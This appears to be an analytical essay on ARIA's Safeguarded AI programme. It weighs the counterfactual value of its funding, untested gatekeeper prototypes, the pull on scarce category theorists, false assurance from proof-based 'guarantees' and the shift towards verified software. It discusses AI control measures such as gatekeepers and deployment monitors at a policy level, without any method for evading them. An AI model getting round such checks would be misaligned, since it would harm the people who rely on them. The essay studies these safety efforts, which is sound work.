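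Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research funding, makes part of that case in *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN* (2025). He argues that many of the greatest successes of ARPA, the US agency that became DARPA, came from unusual contractors that pursued risky ideas but also delivered working technology to users. One was Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which helped to build the forerunner of the internet. Gilliam sees the Topos Institute as a modern example. Start-ups with venture capital usually need a market of about $1 billion and avoid deep scientific risk, and universities reward individual publications rather than software maintenance. A group like Topos can take the scientific risk and maintain the software, provided that a funder like ARIA or DARPA pays.

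Gilliam has a stake in this argument, since his job is to help create more such organisations, and ARIA introduced him to Topos. His piece is also mostly an interview with the head of Topos, Brendan Fong, rather than an assessment of Safeguarded AI. But the gap Gilliam describes is real for one part of the toolkit. An AI company has little reason to build a language in which an oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist can combine their models, which is the kind of problem Fong wants to solve, although it has plenty of reasons to prove things about code.

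Fong also estimated that at least half the money from earlier DARPA contracts paid for work that Topos would have pursued anyway with an undirected grant from the US National Science Foundation. He meant this as a good sign, because the contracts suited his institute's own aims, and he wanted to get the share close to 100%. It is less encouraging for a funder that wants to support work that wouldn't otherwise happen. The work still needed money, so it might not have happened without DARPA, but another public funder might have paid for it.

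The value of q therefore differs across the toolkit. It is probably close to 1 for AI that finds proofs, lower for the shared database, and lowest for the modelling language and the interfaces that would let a grid engineer use it. The redirection moved the applications towards verified software, which AI companies have the most reason to develop themselves. The programme is now more likely to produce something that works, but less likely to produce something that others wouldn't have built.

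By the same calculation, the £18 million that ARIA moved into tooling has to raise the toolkit's chance of success by 0.6 percentage points if nobody else would build the tools, 3 points if q is 0.8, and 12 points if q is 0.95. ARIA would have a good case for spending it on the modelling language and the interfaces, but a poor one for spending it on anything that an AI company would build for its own use.

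### Testing the idea before paying for all of it

A sceptic commenting on *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* objected that most of the effort seemed to be going into mathematical foundations. They doubted, for example, that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and would have started with minimal prototypes that tested the main points in dispute. They expected these prototypes to fail, which was a reason to try them early. If Dalrymple's supporters expected them to work, a success would surprise many people and so be worth demonstrating.

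This would be good advice for any high-risk funder. Suppose the full plan has a 5% chance of working. ARIA first spends £5 million on a prototype, which always passes if the plan can work and passes by luck one time in five if it can't. The chance of a pass is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%.

If ARIA spends the other £54 million only after a pass, it would spend about £18 million on average instead of £59 million, and its chance of success would still be 5%. After a pass, that chance would be 21%. A real test would be less reliable, and a prototype that fails with today's AI might succeed with next year's, but the saving is large enough to allow for some mistakes.

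Kolly and Segerie had proposed such a test. The fastest version of their roadmap called for early experiments in the third quarter of 2023, including a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to choose actions that do well even under the worst of a set of possible models.) About two years after the post, one of them reviewed progress in the comments. The reviewer said Dalrymple had done much better than expected at raising money and building coalitions, but knew of no public prototype. The lack of one was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. The reviewer still considered Dalrymple's plan the only one that could let a very powerful AI end the period of greatest danger in a somewhat democratic way, but thought it probably would not do so in time.

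Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, had no idea what such a game would be, and neither did Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's creators. That is awkward for a proposal meant to be a simple first step. According to a later comment, ARIA had asked for small, self-contained prototypes in settings such as Atari games in a funding call, so the agency had at least accepted the idea.

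ARIA deserves credit for making some of its decisions in stages. For example, it stopped the machine-learning award before paying for it. But it funded much of the theory before anyone had tested a complete gatekeeper, even in a game.

### Scarce mathematicians

Public money can also draw talented people away from other work. Few mathematicians can do what the programme needs. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of articles on infra-Bayesianism. Baez wrote that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". If the programme fails, some of them will have spent years on it that they could have spent on epidemic models or pure mathematics.

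How much is lost depends on where they would have gone instead. Baez gave the start-up Symbolica as a cautionary example. Its founder, George Morgan, received $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla, who added $30 million after the company's researchers turned towards category theory. Morgan hired several category theorists but was never fully convinced by their approach, and after repeated disagreements he fired some of them. Other category theorists have gone to companies that use category theory for data integration or language processing. ARIA offered people with these options a chance to do open research, which outsiders can use even if the programme fails.

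The loss to AI safety is probably small too, because most of these mathematicians would not otherwise have been adjusting language models. The loss to mathematics may be larger. ARIA reduced that loss in November 2025 by letting most of the theory teams set their own research direction, but it also got less for its money, because those teams no longer had to produce anything the toolkit could use.

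### False assurance

The word "guaranteed" could do harm even if every proof is correct. Suppose an uncertified grid controller makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of years, and alert operators catch nine mistakes in ten. The annual risk is 0.1%. A proof then removes every mistake that the world model covers, leaving a 0.3% chance of one that it doesn't. With the same operators, the annual risk falls to 0.03%. But if the company trusts the guarantee, cuts the night shift and catches only half the mistakes, the risk is 0.15%, or half as much again as before anyone proved anything. (These figures are invented.)

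On an early web page that Baez quoted, ARIA promised quantitative guarantees like those people expect "for nuclear power and passenger aviation". Kolly and Segerie used similar examples, such as Airbus models that have never had a severe accident. But those safety records also owe a great deal to decades of operation, fault investigations, and regulators who can ground an aircraft, none of which supports a certificate for a new controller.

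Defenders can reply that the programme's documents state the conditions of the guarantee and call for a monitor during use. Fong described the result more cautiously, as very strong evidence or "almost guarantees" that a system is safe enough to deploy. This is a better description, but people outside the field will mostly hear the word "guarantee". ARIA could print the main assumptions and the events that would void the certificate on the first page of each one. It could also advise operators not to reduce their supervision until they have records of how often such events occur.

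One commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post thought Dalrymple wanted an infeasible degree of rigour in order to be more than 95% confident of success. The commenter proposed using a less precise world model and testing the AI in many different simulated worlds, which might give 80% confidence. In the commenter's view, that would be too little for a superintelligence but possibly a great improvement for many ordinary systems.

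### A bet with a different payoff

The redirection changed what the public stands to gain. Suppose the original programme, if it succeeded, would have cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain by one in 10,000. With 69 million people, that would save 6,900 lives on average. At £2 million a life, the benefit would be £13.8 billion, so the programme would have needed only a 0.4% chance of success to break even. In the earlier example, the cybersecurity benefits were worth £3 billion, so the programme needed a 2% chance, before allowing for tools that would have arrived anyway.

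A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* said that better software security would be great and that AI might make it affordable, but that it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Arb Research makes the same distinction, leaving security and resilience out of its review. Anyone who supported the programme as a hedge against catastrophe has reason to feel that ARIA has replaced it with something more ordinary.

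However, the larger payoff also depended on an international agreement. If the chance of an agreement was only one in 100, the £13.8 billion falls to £138 million, and the programme would have needed a 43% chance of technical success. Once Dalrymple had concluded that such an agreement was politically unachievable, keeping the old aim would have been the worse bet. Nobody could have measured a reduction of one in 10,000 either, whereas people can count the attacks that a verified component withstood.

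Verified software is related to the programme's original subject. The appendix to Kolly and Segerie's post, most of which Dalrymple wrote, had already called it a natural intermediate step to scale up the process that produced the verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert. The author who reviewed the plan two years later suggested another fallback in case formal proof turned out to be too hard. AI could still help people build powerful systems out of code they can read, using ordinary software engineering.

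These spillovers are the programme's most dependable benefits because they don't require a gatekeeper. But they are also the benefits that companies are most likely to provide without ARIA, so the calculation should use a high value of q for them.

### Official scrutiny

The 2022 Act requires the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, to audit ARIA's accounts. The audit covers the whole agency and checks that ARIA has reported its spending accurately and used the money as Parliament intended, but not whether Safeguarded AI was a good idea. Parliament also left ARIA out of the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency, so outsiders couldn't use that law to request the machine-learning proposals or the 12-month reviews of the software projects.

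An evaluation of the programme itself would have to estimate q, and the applicants ARIA turned down would be a good place to start. If half of them went on to build similar tools with other funding, ARIA's grants probably changed much less than its list of projects suggests. The teams that reached the final stage of the machine-learning competition would be especially informative, because an evaluator can find out how much of what they proposed now exists, who built it, and whether Dalrymple was right that it would arrive by default.
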